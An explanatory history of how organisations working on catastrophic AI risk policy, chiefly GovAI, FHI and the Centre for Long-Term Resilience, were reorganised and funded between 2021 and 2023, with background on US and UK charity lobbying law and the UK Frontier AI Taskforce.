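# How the organisations working on catastrophic AI risk policy were rebuilt, 2021–2023

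## Who worked on catastrophic AI risk policy before 2021, and what kinds of work there were

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. Some people try to reduce it by working on the technology, and others work on AI governance, the study and design of the rules, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI. In 2020 the governance field consisted of a few university groups, a charity that also ran public campaigns, a think tank in Washington and some staff at two AI companies. Between 2021 and 2023 it became a set of specialised organisations, including think tanks, testers of AI models, data providers, pollsters, fellowship programmes and lobbying groups.

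The community was very small before 2021. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (January 2022), Sam Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. The number in 2020 was probably lower. Many of these people belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Their largest funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

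### The organisations in 2020

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005. Its members studied large questions about the human future, and AI became one of their main subjects while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller on machines far more capable than people. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, put the institute's peak at around 40 staff, just before the pandemic. Those staff included people who worked on biological risk, population ethics and other topics with no link to AI policy.

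FHI's governance work began in earnest in 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to set up a Governance of AI Program. Sandberg recalls the reasoning that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy safe systems was a separate problem. The programme became the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. It had five full-time researchers that year, seven core researchers in 2019, and nine by the time of its annual report for 2020, along with a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. GovAI left Oxford in 2021.

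Dafoe began by setting out what the field should study in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda that had circulated as a draft since July 2017. Other early work was more concrete. A 2018 report by Miles Brundage and many co-authors described how criminals and states might misuse AI, and more than 50 news outlets covered it. Jeffrey Ding wrote a study of China's AI strategy the same year. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI and who should regulate it, and published the results in 2019.

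GovAI also had some contact with governments. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence in 2018. GovAI reported that in 2019 Ding and an affiliate, Helen Toner, testified to the US Congress about AI in China, and that the group led a joint submission to the US government on technical standards for AI. On its *About Us* page, GovAI described itself as a group that "actively advises governments and industry leaders". Most of its output was academic, however. For 2020 it counted two major reports, 15 academic publications, a syllabus and five opinion pieces or blog posts, and its list of public work for the year includes only one response to a government consultation.

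The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. AI was one of its four research areas, alongside biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risks in general. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020), which covers May to September of that year, gives no staff total but lists six new researchers. Three of them came to work on AI: one on measuring the abilities of AI systems, one on global governance of high-stakes uses and one on AI ethics and policy.

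The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was an independent American charity, not part of a university. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, ran it on nights and weekends alongside his professorship at MIT. FLI did some research and gave grants, including $276,000 to GovAI and $2 million, funded by Elon Musk, to ten projects on the safety of highly capable AI. It was the only group on this list that regularly addressed the general public. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) describes how FLI persuaded leading AI companies and researchers to pledge not to build lethal autonomous weapons. In 2020 it worked on a YouTube video about AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology that drew about a million views.

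In early 2019, Georgetown University in Washington opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Its director was Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. The reference entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists more than 50 full-time staff by July 2022, and the centre presumably had fewer in 2020. CSET studied how new technology in general relates to national and international security, so only part of its work concerned catastrophic risk.

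The last two groups were policy staff at OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, the companies building the technology. They were few compared with the companies' engineers, and they often published with the academics. OpenAI researchers led a 2020 report on how AI developers could let outsiders check their promises about safety. Three of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers and six were GovAI affiliates. A GovAI paper on cooperation between AI systems had eight authors, six of whom worked at DeepMind.

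The organisations had separate names and budgets but divided the work between them loosely, and people often held posts at two of them at once. GovAI's 2019 report lists Brundage as a member of both GovAI and OpenAI, and three CSET staff were GovAI affiliates in 2020. When the European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI that year, FLI, CSER, FHI and several other groups prepared their responses together, although each submitted its own.

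### The stages of policy work

Clarke's overview gives a useful vocabulary for that labour. It arranges the work on a spectrum from foundational to applied.

Strategy research, at the foundational end, aims to find out which high-level goals are worth pursuing, and forecasting is a typical example. In 2017 Katja Grace, with Dafoe and others, reported a survey of machine-learning researchers, who expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave some probability to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Clarke points out that slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising if very powerful AI is close, and that the whole subject may deserve a lower priority if such AI is far off.

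Clarke calls the next, more targeted kind of work tactics research. The researcher takes a goal as given and looks for a plan to achieve it. Clarke's example is the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at GovAI proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away a substantial part of its profits if it ever captured an extremely large share of the world economy. The promise costs the company little while such profits are remote. It could reduce inequality later and weaken the incentive to race to be first now.

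Policy development means turning a general goal into a proposal that a government or company could adopt. Somebody has to settle the exact request, the wording and the legal instrument, since a small loophole can make a rule useless. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed one such problem in its response to the Commission's white paper. A regulator can test an ordinary product before it goes on sale, but some AI systems keep learning from their users afterwards, so a year later the system is no longer the one that was tested. FLI's policy specialist Jared Brown says in *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021) that FLI suggested rules on liability and enforcement after sale to deal with this.

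Advocacy is any public or private effort to win support for a policy, including deciding who should make the request, to whom and when. CSER's response to the same white paper was closer to advocacy. The Commission had already proposed that independent centres test high-risk AI systems before use, and CSER's main recommendation was to keep that proposal without weakening it. The two responses went to the same officials in the same consultation, which suggests how easily policy development and advocacy overlap in practice.

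Implementation is the work of carrying out a policy. Civil servants do it for governments, and staff do it for companies. For example, researchers had been debating whether AI developers should publish everything, and in 2019 OpenAI's staff had to apply an answer to a particular language model, GPT-2. Because of worries about misuse, OpenAI withheld the full version at first, then released larger versions in steps over several months.

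Clarke places one more activity, field-building, outside the spectrum. It brings new people into the work or makes the existing people more effective. GovAI's fellowship, which started in 2019, drew over 250 applications for five places in its first summer.

Ideas may pass down this line more than once, since a proposal that fails in a meeting with officials may need more research. Clarke notes that policy work in general takes less solitary thought than research and more conversation, for instance to learn who has authority over a decision and what they want. A single organisation can also do work in several of Clarke's categories. By Clarke's account, CSET did mostly tactics research, policy development and advocacy, but its mapping of the semiconductor supply chain counted as strategy research.

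Most of this community avoided public advocacy before 2021. Its members were unsure which policies would help, and they feared that campaigning too early could lock in bad rules or make the subject partisan. They also expected careful research to earn more trust from officials and AI companies.

### The legal line between research and lobbying

Lobbying is one part of advocacy, and the law treats it differently from the rest. Under US tax law, it means trying to influence specific legislation, either by contacting legislators (direct lobbying) or by urging the public to contact them (grassroots lobbying). "Specific legislation" includes concrete proposals for laws as well as bills that have been introduced. It does not include executive agency regulations, so a charity can press a government department about a new rule without lobbying in this sense. The law on lobbying disclosure has its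 own definition, which includes many contacts with senior executive officials.

Most American research charities, universities included, are 501(c)(3) organisations, after the section of the tax code that describes them. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return the charity may not support or oppose candidates for office at all, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what it does. Because nobody has defined "substantial" precisely, many charities choose an alternative test under section 501(h), which sets limits in dollars. A charity may then spend on lobbying

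- 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending on its charitable purposes,
- 15% of the next $500,000,
- 10% of the next $500,000, and
- 5% of anything above that, up to a total of $1 million a year.

No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means appeals to the public. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend $250,000 on lobbying, including up to $62,500 on grassroots lobbying. Staff time counts towards both limits.

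"Nonpartisan analysis, study or research" has its own exemption from the definition of lobbying, even if it reaches a firm conclusion about a bill. It must set out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, and it cannot directly urge them to act on the legislation. The charity also cannot send it only to people on one side.

Suppose a charity favours a law requiring companies to have a licence to train the most capable AI models. It publishes a long report that explains the risks, compares licensing with other options, gives the main objections and concludes that Congress should pass the licensing bill. It posts the report online and sends it to legislators of both parties. The report is research even though it endorses the bill, so none of its cost counts against the lobbying limit. The next day a member of staff emails a senator asking them to vote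 for the bill. The email refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and goes to a legislator, so it is direct lobbying, and the time spent on it counts. If the charity instead takes out a newspaper advertisement asking the public to ring their senators about the bill, that is grassroots lobbying.

A group that wants to send many such emails can set itself up as a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation, which may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts. Some movements run one organisation of each type, with separate accounts, so that deductible gifts pay for research and other money pays for lobbying. Private foundations have a reason to prefer funding research, because they owe a tax on grants they earmark for lobbying, although they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

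New projects often begin with neither status. In a fiscal sponsorship, an established charity lets a new project use its legal status, payroll and accounts, usually for a percentage of the project's income. The founders can accept tax-deductible gifts and hire people within weeks, without waiting for the tax authorities to approve a new charity. In the most common form, the project is legally part of the sponsor. The sponsor is responsible for what the project does, and any lobbying by the project counts towards the sponsor's limit.

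FHI, GovAI and CSER came under British law, which limits charities' political activity differently. A charity in England and Wales cannot exist for a political purpose or support a party or candidate. It may campaign to change the law when that serves its charitable purpose, with no percentage cap, as long as political activity is not all it does. Separate rules apply to campaign spending before elections. A British charity for reducing catastrophic risk could therefore ask a member of Parliament to vote for a licensing bill without counting the hours it spent lobbying. *Report Jan-June 2020* lists among CSER's results the launch of a Future Generations Bill that drew on its research.

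## GovAI leaves Oxford, 2021–2022

By 2020 GovAI had become the largest team within FHI, but it was not a separate legal entity. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which handled its hiring and grants. By the end of 2022 GovAI had left the university, found a new legal host and set up a team to write policy proposals.

### The hiring freeze at FHI

From 2020, according to Sandberg, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring staff or raising money. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and reports that it also kept new people out of FHI's programme for young researchers. Much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy had given FHI in 2018, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history, was never spent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had too little administrative capacity to process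 the hires, even before the freeze.

FHI's staff saw the freeze as part of a longer quarrel. By their count, one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. The researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to extend his Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world, and a donor offered to pay. The university found the grant too hard to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

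The faculty had grievances too. According to Ough, FHI's staff used Gmail instead of university email, travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying monthly charges on a SIM card they had bought for a guest. These were small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI before he ran CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI had also outgrown the faculty. Most of its staff were not philosophers, and they cared less than the faculty did about publishing in prestigious journals. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement, so most of the evidence about the freeze comes from people who worked at FHI.

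### How GovAI left

GovAI announced in June 2021 that it would leave Oxford. Dafoe, its director, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. GovAI needed him to hold posts at both places to remain an Oxford research centre, but the university told it that he could not. GovAI decided to become an independent nonprofit, and at the time of the announcement it was still forming a board and seeking funding. It expected Dafoe to stay on as co-leader, and it named five people from FHI who were likely to play a large part if the university agreed.

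By the relaunch on 29 October 2021, GovAI had changed its leadership plan. Ben Garfinkel, one of those five, ran the organisation as acting director. He had helped to found GovAI's forerunner, a research group at Yale, and still held a post at FHI. Dafoe became president, an advisory and research role that he combined with leading DeepMind's team on long-term strategy and governance. He also sat on a new advisory board with Helen Toner, the philosopher Toby Ord, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. GovAI's office was in Oxford, in the same building as FHI.

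GovAI still had no legal status of its own. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement and was later renamed Effective Ventures, became its temporary fiscal sponsor. The charity's trustees had ultimate authority over GovAI, although GovAI ran its own programmes. The arrangement lasted until 2024, when GovAI set up its own legal entities (GovAI, *Annual Report 2024*, 2025). The entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, dates GovAI's independence to June 2021, but that was only the month of the announcement.

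GovAI reported on 5 January 2022 that it had raised $3.8 million. According to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a grant page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended a December 2021 grant of $2,537,600 over two years, which went through the Centre for Effective Altruism. If the $3.8 million includes this grant, a single funder supplied about two-thirds of the money. The other donors included Jaan Tallinn, two grant-makers close to effective altruism and a nonprofit that asked to remain anonymous. GovAI said only that the nonprofit's own funding came from outside the AI industry.

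### Two explanations for the move

In FHI's final report, Sandberg gives a different reason for the split. He writes that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the faculty's administration had imposed.

The dual appointment explains the timing, and why a whole research centre had to move when one man changed jobs. The freeze explains these less well, because it had begun months earlier and GovAI had stayed. Oxford's refusal does not explain why GovAI chose to become a nonprofit, since in principle it could have looked for another director with an Oxford post, or for another university. GovAI partly explained the choice in its announcement. It had already considered setting up a nonprofit, which would have "much lower administrative overhead", and most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway. In January 2022 Garfinkel wrote that leaving had given GovAI more flexibility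 in several areas, including hiring and fundraising, the two activities the faculty had frozen.

GovAI wrote in June 2021, when several of its future staff needed the university's permission to take part, so it had good reason to be tactful. Sandberg wrote after the faculty had closed his institute. Most likely, the bureaucracy made GovAI want to leave and Dafoe's offer forced it to decide.

### The conflict-of-interest debate

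A reader commented on the June announcement that a DeepMind employee who helped to lead GovAI's research would have a severe conflict of interest. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and regulation of AI companies can affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included which legal tools a state could use to control AI companies and how the companies would respond. The commenter also worried about subjects that GovAI might choose to avoid. In January 2022 the commenter withdrew a claim that Alphabet was legally bound to try to maximise its share price, but the objection does not depend on that claim, since employees have ordinary reasons to favour their employer.

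GovAI replied that it would go on studying regulation. It described most of its policy work so far as "(small c) conservative" and said it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not settled its rules on conflicts of interest but expected to have a board without a majority from industry, academia or the policy world. People with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decision. For example, GovAI said an AI company's employee should have no say in a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behaved.

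That GovAI's earlier work was cautious does not resolve the worry about omissions, because an organisation that rarely judges companies looks much the same from outside whether or not a company has influenced it. Recusal is also easier to apply to a finished report than to the choice of what to study.

GovAI published its principles at the relaunch. In a later version, from its years under Effective Ventures, GovAI set out these rules:

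- The director, Garfinkel, makes the final decisions, except those that properly belong to the advisory board or the sponsor's trustees.
- Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest must withdraw from the decision.
- Those with a strong conflict must also refrain from giving opinions or anything else that might bias it.
- GovAI "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations", and it refuses any donation that it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work.

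The same commenter had read the first version and welcomed much of it, but wanted a stronger rule on money. The commenter proposed permanently ruling out donations from companies, because even the possibility of a future donation could influence GovAI. GovAI would also have to judge which gifts might compromise it when it was most tempted to accept them. The commenter suggested that every board member should have to approve any donor from outside effective altruism. Neither idea appears in the later rules, which kept the word "currently".

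Dafoe's position was also awkward because he had the plainest conflict of interest but chaired the advisory board. That board was due to become GovAI's governing board, and so supervise the director, once GovAI had its own legal status. Until then its recommendations were not binding, but GovAI promised to follow them. Dafoe never chaired the governing board, because he and Cotra left when it formally began work in 2024. Jeffrey Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh later joined Ord, McCauley and Toner on it. In August 2025 GovAI's *Team* page still listed Dafoe, by then Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, as an affiliate.

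The rules covered donations and decisions but could do little about staff members' career interests. Anne le Roux, who had helped to set up the independent GovAI, left in early 2023 for the AI company Anthropic. Emma Bluemke, who managed its research, also joined Anthropic later, and Joslyn Barnhart, a senior member of the 2021 team, went to Google DeepMind. A researcher who hopes to work at such a company may hesitate to criticise it, even if the company has never given GovAI money.

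### The Policy Team

In its reply to the commenter, GovAI had described most of its research as "fairly foundational", with a recent turn towards concrete advice. On 1 August 2022, Markus Anderljung announced a Policy Team to work on such advice. He led it from the San Francisco Bay Area, with Lennart Heim and Jonas Schuett as the other members. GovAI wanted more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. The team would concentrate on developing policy, mainly for the United States, Britain, the European Union and AI companies.

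Heim specialised in compute governance, which means governing AI by controlling computing power, or "compute". The team wanted to know whether governments could use compute to monitor what AI systems can do, restrict access to them or pick out risky systems for closer inspection. A later report by Heim, Anderljung and others gave reasons this might work. Developers need a great deal of compute to build the most capable models. Unlike data or algorithms, compute is physical, so a government can detect it, measure it and deny it to someone. A very small number of companies also control key steps in making the chips. Heim and his co-authors also warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power. In 2023, Janet Egan and Heim proposed that companies renting out compute should have to check who their customers are, much as banks do.

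Schuett studied corporate governance, including how a board of directors could best supervise managers, how to design an ethics board and what AI companies could learn from risk management in other industries. In 2023 he and colleagues asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements on what the leading companies should do. They found high levels of agreement on many safety measures, and the results circulated widely among policymakers in Britain and the EU, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). The survey could not test whether the measures the experts recommended would reduce the risk.

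Third, the team studied which regulations governments could already adopt to help manage the risks of more advanced future systems, and whether those regulations should apply to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products depend on. Anderljung later led a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

The team planned to try several methods. One was to start from a good outcome, such as an effective international treaty on AI, and work backwards to steps that someone could take today. Another was to prepare for a particular event, such as a US government decision to invest in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme. The team might also define an intermediate goal and look for ways to reach it. Anderljung's example was to have outside experts examine the most powerful models without helping others copy their capabilities. More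 immediately, the team would assess existing proposals, such as admitting more skilled immigrants, and advise on the design of the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers access to computing power.

The announcement also distinguished policy development from advocacy. The team planned to spend some time advising decision-makers and arguing for its recommendations, but expected "to lean heavily on other actors for that".

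In practice GovAI advised governments a good deal. In 2023 it wrote memos for British officials and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to help with implementation. It sent comments on chip export controls to the US Department of Commerce, and Garfinkel and Anderljung met policymakers in Washington. In 2024 Anderljung became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. None of this was public campaigning, and the comments on export controls concerned agency rules, which fall outside the American tax definition of lobbying.

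Heim left for RAND, and in 2024 GovAI replaced the Policy Team with smaller groups that it could rearrange as needs changed. Schuett took charge of the risk management group, and Anderljung became director of all policy and research.

### Growth from 2022 to 2025

GovAI had 12 fellows in 2022, who spent three months on a supervised research project while learning about the field. GovAI's annual reports up to *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show that the programme and the rest of the organisation then grew every year.

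| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year, including visitors | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Fellows | 24 | 36 | 74 or 81 |
| Applications for fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

GovAI gives both figures for its fellows in 2025. By either figure, the number of places at least doubled in a year, partly because GovAI ran three groups instead of two. The fellowship still became much harder to enter. About one in 28 applicants got a place in 2023, compared with one in 270 the year after. Public interest in AI had risen steeply by then, which probably explains much of the change.

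Many fellows moved into the institutions that GovAI hoped to influence. Former fellows took jobs at Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the EU's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. Others joined RAND, the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About 60% of former fellows held a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. In GovAI's 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent thought that the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. These are respondents' own guesses, with no comparison group, and people who could win such competitive places might have done well without the fellowship.

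GovAI also offered one-year posts to more experienced researchers, whom it called research scholars, and supported 15 of them in 2025. One former scholar, Elizabeth Seger, went on to direct digital policy at the British think tank Demos. Another founded an organisation that arranges talks on AI governance between American and Chinese researchers.

The growth depended heavily on one funder. In 2023 GovAI drew on $4.2 million in donations, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $3 million in May of that year, as Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023) shows. By early 2024 GovAI expected a further commitment that would cover most of its costs for two years. It wanted more donors and planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, but in its next annual report it was planning to hire one in 2025. GovAI had not taken money from companies, but most of its work would have been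 at risk if Open Philanthropy had stopped giving.

When GovAI left its sponsor, Effective Ventures, in 2024, it registered an American 501(c)(3) charity and made its British company a subsidiary. Most of its staff worked in Britain, but the parent charity was now subject to American limits on lobbying. GovAI also had to set up the administration that Effective Ventures had provided, and it more than doubled its operations team that year.

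In April 2025 GovAI moved from Oxford to King's Cross in central London to be nearer to policymakers and other organisations and to recruit from a larger pool of people. Facilities and equipment, including fitting out the new office, made up about a fifth of its spending that year.

Progress in Washington was slower. GovAI wrote in its report on 2023 that it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers there, but it spent comparatively little time with American policymakers in 2024. It ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025. For 2026 it planned an office in the city, a larger summer fellowship and a part-time course open to staff from Congress and the executive branch. It expected about 100 fellows that year across its American and British programmes.

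### The end of FHI

FHI's position worsened after GovAI left. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that this "set us back administratively by about a year". FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. According to FHI's staff, the university reacted badly to this.

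The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could not hire replacements for the people who left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had shut it down himself in 2019 or 2020.

If GovAI had stayed, the freeze would presumably have kept it from hiring or raising money in 2022 and 2023, just as governments began asking for advice on AI. Its staff would probably have lost their contracts along with the rest of FHI's staff. The faculty might have made an exception for GovAI, and FHI might have been stronger if it had kept its largest team. But by the time FHI closed in April 2024, GovAI already had its own staff, budget and legal home. It had 25 people the following month.

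## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the British government, 2021–2023

While GovAI was moving out of Oxford, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a small London think tank, was trying to get British officials to plan for the same dangers. Its founders came from government rather than universities, and it is based in Whitehall, where the main ministries have their offices.

### From Alpenglow to CLTR

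Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the group, first called Alpenglow. Mercer is a lawyer who had run external affairs at the Department for International Development and written speeches in the secretary of state's office. Before that, according to his CSER profile, he helped manage a public affairs consultancy. Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, according to her CSER profile.

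The exact founding date is unclear, because CLTR gives it only as "five years ago" on an undated web page. The company existed by January 2021, when it got a grant of $1,013,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Alpenglow Group Limited* (2026). The money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn makes many of his donations. By June 2021 the group was using its new name, CLTR, in public. A year later it had received more than $2.8 million, according to the EA Forum's entry on CLTR.

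The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says it was founded because urgent political problems continually crowd out important long-term ones in government. It offers officials "extra hands" and non-partisan expert advice. It credits effective altruism with the idea of focusing on problems that are important, neglected and tractable.

### How CLTR works

CLTR treats AI as one of several extreme risks, alongside engineered pandemics, and pays as much attention to how the government manages risk in general. If a ministry never rehearses its plans, or no minister is responsible for a risk, the same problems follow whether the threat is a pandemic or AI. This approach gave CLTR a reason to talk to officials who had no particular interest in AI, especially after Covid-19.

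Much of the work of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is private. It briefs officials, runs workshops, looks for weaknesses in draft policies and helps to place outside experts in government, so its published submissions show only part of what it did. Between September 2022 and February 2023, CLTR responded to the government's new Resilience Framework and its plans for regulating AI, and sent evidence to two House of Commons committees and the public inquiry into the pandemic.

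In 2023 CLTR and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a guide to AI risk for policymakers. Its main conclusion, according to CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023), was that Britain was not resilient enough. The guide sorts risks by whether they arise while developers design, train and test a system, when people first use it, or over the longer term.

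CLTR did both policy development and advocacy, whereas GovAI's Policy Team planned to leave most advocacy to others. The two groups still shared people. Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, came from Cambridge, and GovAI lists her as an affiliate and a co-author of its 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI.

### What "Future Proof" asked for

CLTR published its main set of proposals in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) on 2 June 2021. The eleven authors included staff of CLTR, CSER and FHI. Whittlestone (then at CSER), Markus Anderljung (GovAI) and Jade Leung contributed the AI chapter. Leung advised OpenAI on governance and policy and sat on CLTR's board.

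The authors wanted action within 12 months and costed many of their requests for the government's coming spending review. On AI, Ord and colleagues asked for

- £600,000 a year to track progress in AI and anticipate its effects,
- £1.5 million a year to place technical experts in Parliament and the civil service, on the model of the American fellowship TechCongress,
- £200,000 a year to stress-test computer and AI systems from development to retirement,
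- a promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and British efforts to make this an international norm,
- a new Ministry of Defence definition of lethal autonomous weapons, because the existing one required almost human-level intelligence and so covered nothing that anyone was building, and
- £35 million a year for computing power that researchers could use free of charge for AI safety and other socially beneficial work.

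They also wanted more money for AI safety research. Outside the AI chapter, they proposed a government Chief Risk Officer and a permanent "red team" that would run exercises to expose weaknesses in the government's plans.

In 2021 CLTR mostly asked the state to understand AI better and to be careful with its own systems. None of its AI requests would have imposed a duty on an AI company, though in the biosecurity chapter it asked for rules requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders for dangerous pathogens.

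### Which requests the government later met

Several of these ideas appeared in government policy within about two years. By the end of October 2023 the government was supporting a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, Isambard-AI, as the first part of a national AI Research Resource. It had also hired technical experts, though directly rather than through a fellowship, and started testing advanced models.

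CLTR had asked for no AI at all in the Ministry of Defence's strategic systems. In its AI policy of June 2022, the ministry promised only to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, however it used AI in those systems. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee was still asking the government to adopt a workable definition of autonomous weapons.

These similarities do not prove that CLTR changed government policy. *Future Proof* itself noted that the government had already committed to a national resilience strategy and was preparing an AI strategy. Many researchers wanted public computing power, and the United States was planning a similar resource. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also gave ministers a reason to act that they did not have in 2021. Stronger evidence would be an official's account of a decision that changed after a CLTR briefing, or a policy paper that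 credited CLTR with an idea.

Leung helped write the request for more technical experts in government. Two years later, in October 2023, she left OpenAI to join the government's new AI team.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce as employer and customer

The government announced this team in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding, Computer Weekly reported. In a statement to UK Parliament, a minister said the original aim was to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI". Safety research soon became the main task. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. On 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) took its new name and published its first progress report.

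Hogarth wrote that he had found one frontier AI researcher in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which employed about 1,500 civil servants. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join and had three years of experience. Hogarth used a crude measure of progress, the sum of the researchers' years of experience, and counted 50 years after 11 weeks and 150 by the end of October.

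The Taskforce recruited people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from the AI safety groups Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, became research director. The Taskforce also hired Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on ethics in machine learning, to help study AI's effects on society.

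The Taskforce relied on outside partners for some of its work. It named six in September, three more in October, and the last two in its second progress report on 30 October.

| Partner | Type of organisation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Nonprofit evaluator | Assess risks from models just beyond the current frontier, in time for the AI Safety Summit in November |
| Redwood Research | AI safety nonprofit | Contribute to the same work |
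| RAND | Nonprofit research organisation | Contribute to the same work |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity company | Study risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Nonprofit that develops new forms of governance | Lend its two co-founders to design tests of models' social effects |
| Center for AI Safety | AI safety nonprofit | Connect the Taskforce with other scientists before the summit |
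| Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific | Two AI companies and a biosecurity consultancy | Study how AI improves people's abilities in specialised fields, and the risks around existing safeguards |
| Apollo Research | AI safety evaluator | Help the Taskforce to understand how people might lose control of AI |
| OpenMined | Open-source software nonprofit | Build tools for safety research across governments and research groups |

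Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* gives a single description of the task shared by Advai, Faculty and Gryphon. The other descriptions come from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which published no contract values in either report. CLTR and GovAI were not among the partners. The Taskforce wanted technical work, mostly tests and software, and the two think tanks mainly wrote policy.

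Apollo Research also advised the Taskforce on its future. On 11 October it announced, in *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that it had shared two policy recommendations, and the Taskforce named it as a partner 19 days later. Apollo knew the subject well, so the Taskforce had reason to listen, but a group working for a public body has a stake in the plans it recommends to that body.

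### What changed when the government took over

Nonprofits started testing AI models for dangerous abilities before any government did. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, but only because those companies agreed. In June 2023 several large AI companies promised the British government early and deeper access to their models. This promise was also voluntary, but breaking a promise to a prime minister would embarrass a company more than refusing a request from a small nonprofit.

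The government could also provide classified knowledge. Testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon requires people who know how weapons work, and much of that information is secret. The Taskforce's advisory board included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Accountability also changed. A nonprofit's director answers to a board and, in practice, to donors. The Taskforce was part of a ministry, so its most senior civil servant was responsible for the spending, the Treasury's usual controls applied, and ministers answered to Parliament. It therefore could not campaign for a law that ministers opposed. The nonprofits still could, but some had lost staff to the Taskforce, and others now had it as a customer and might not want to offend it.

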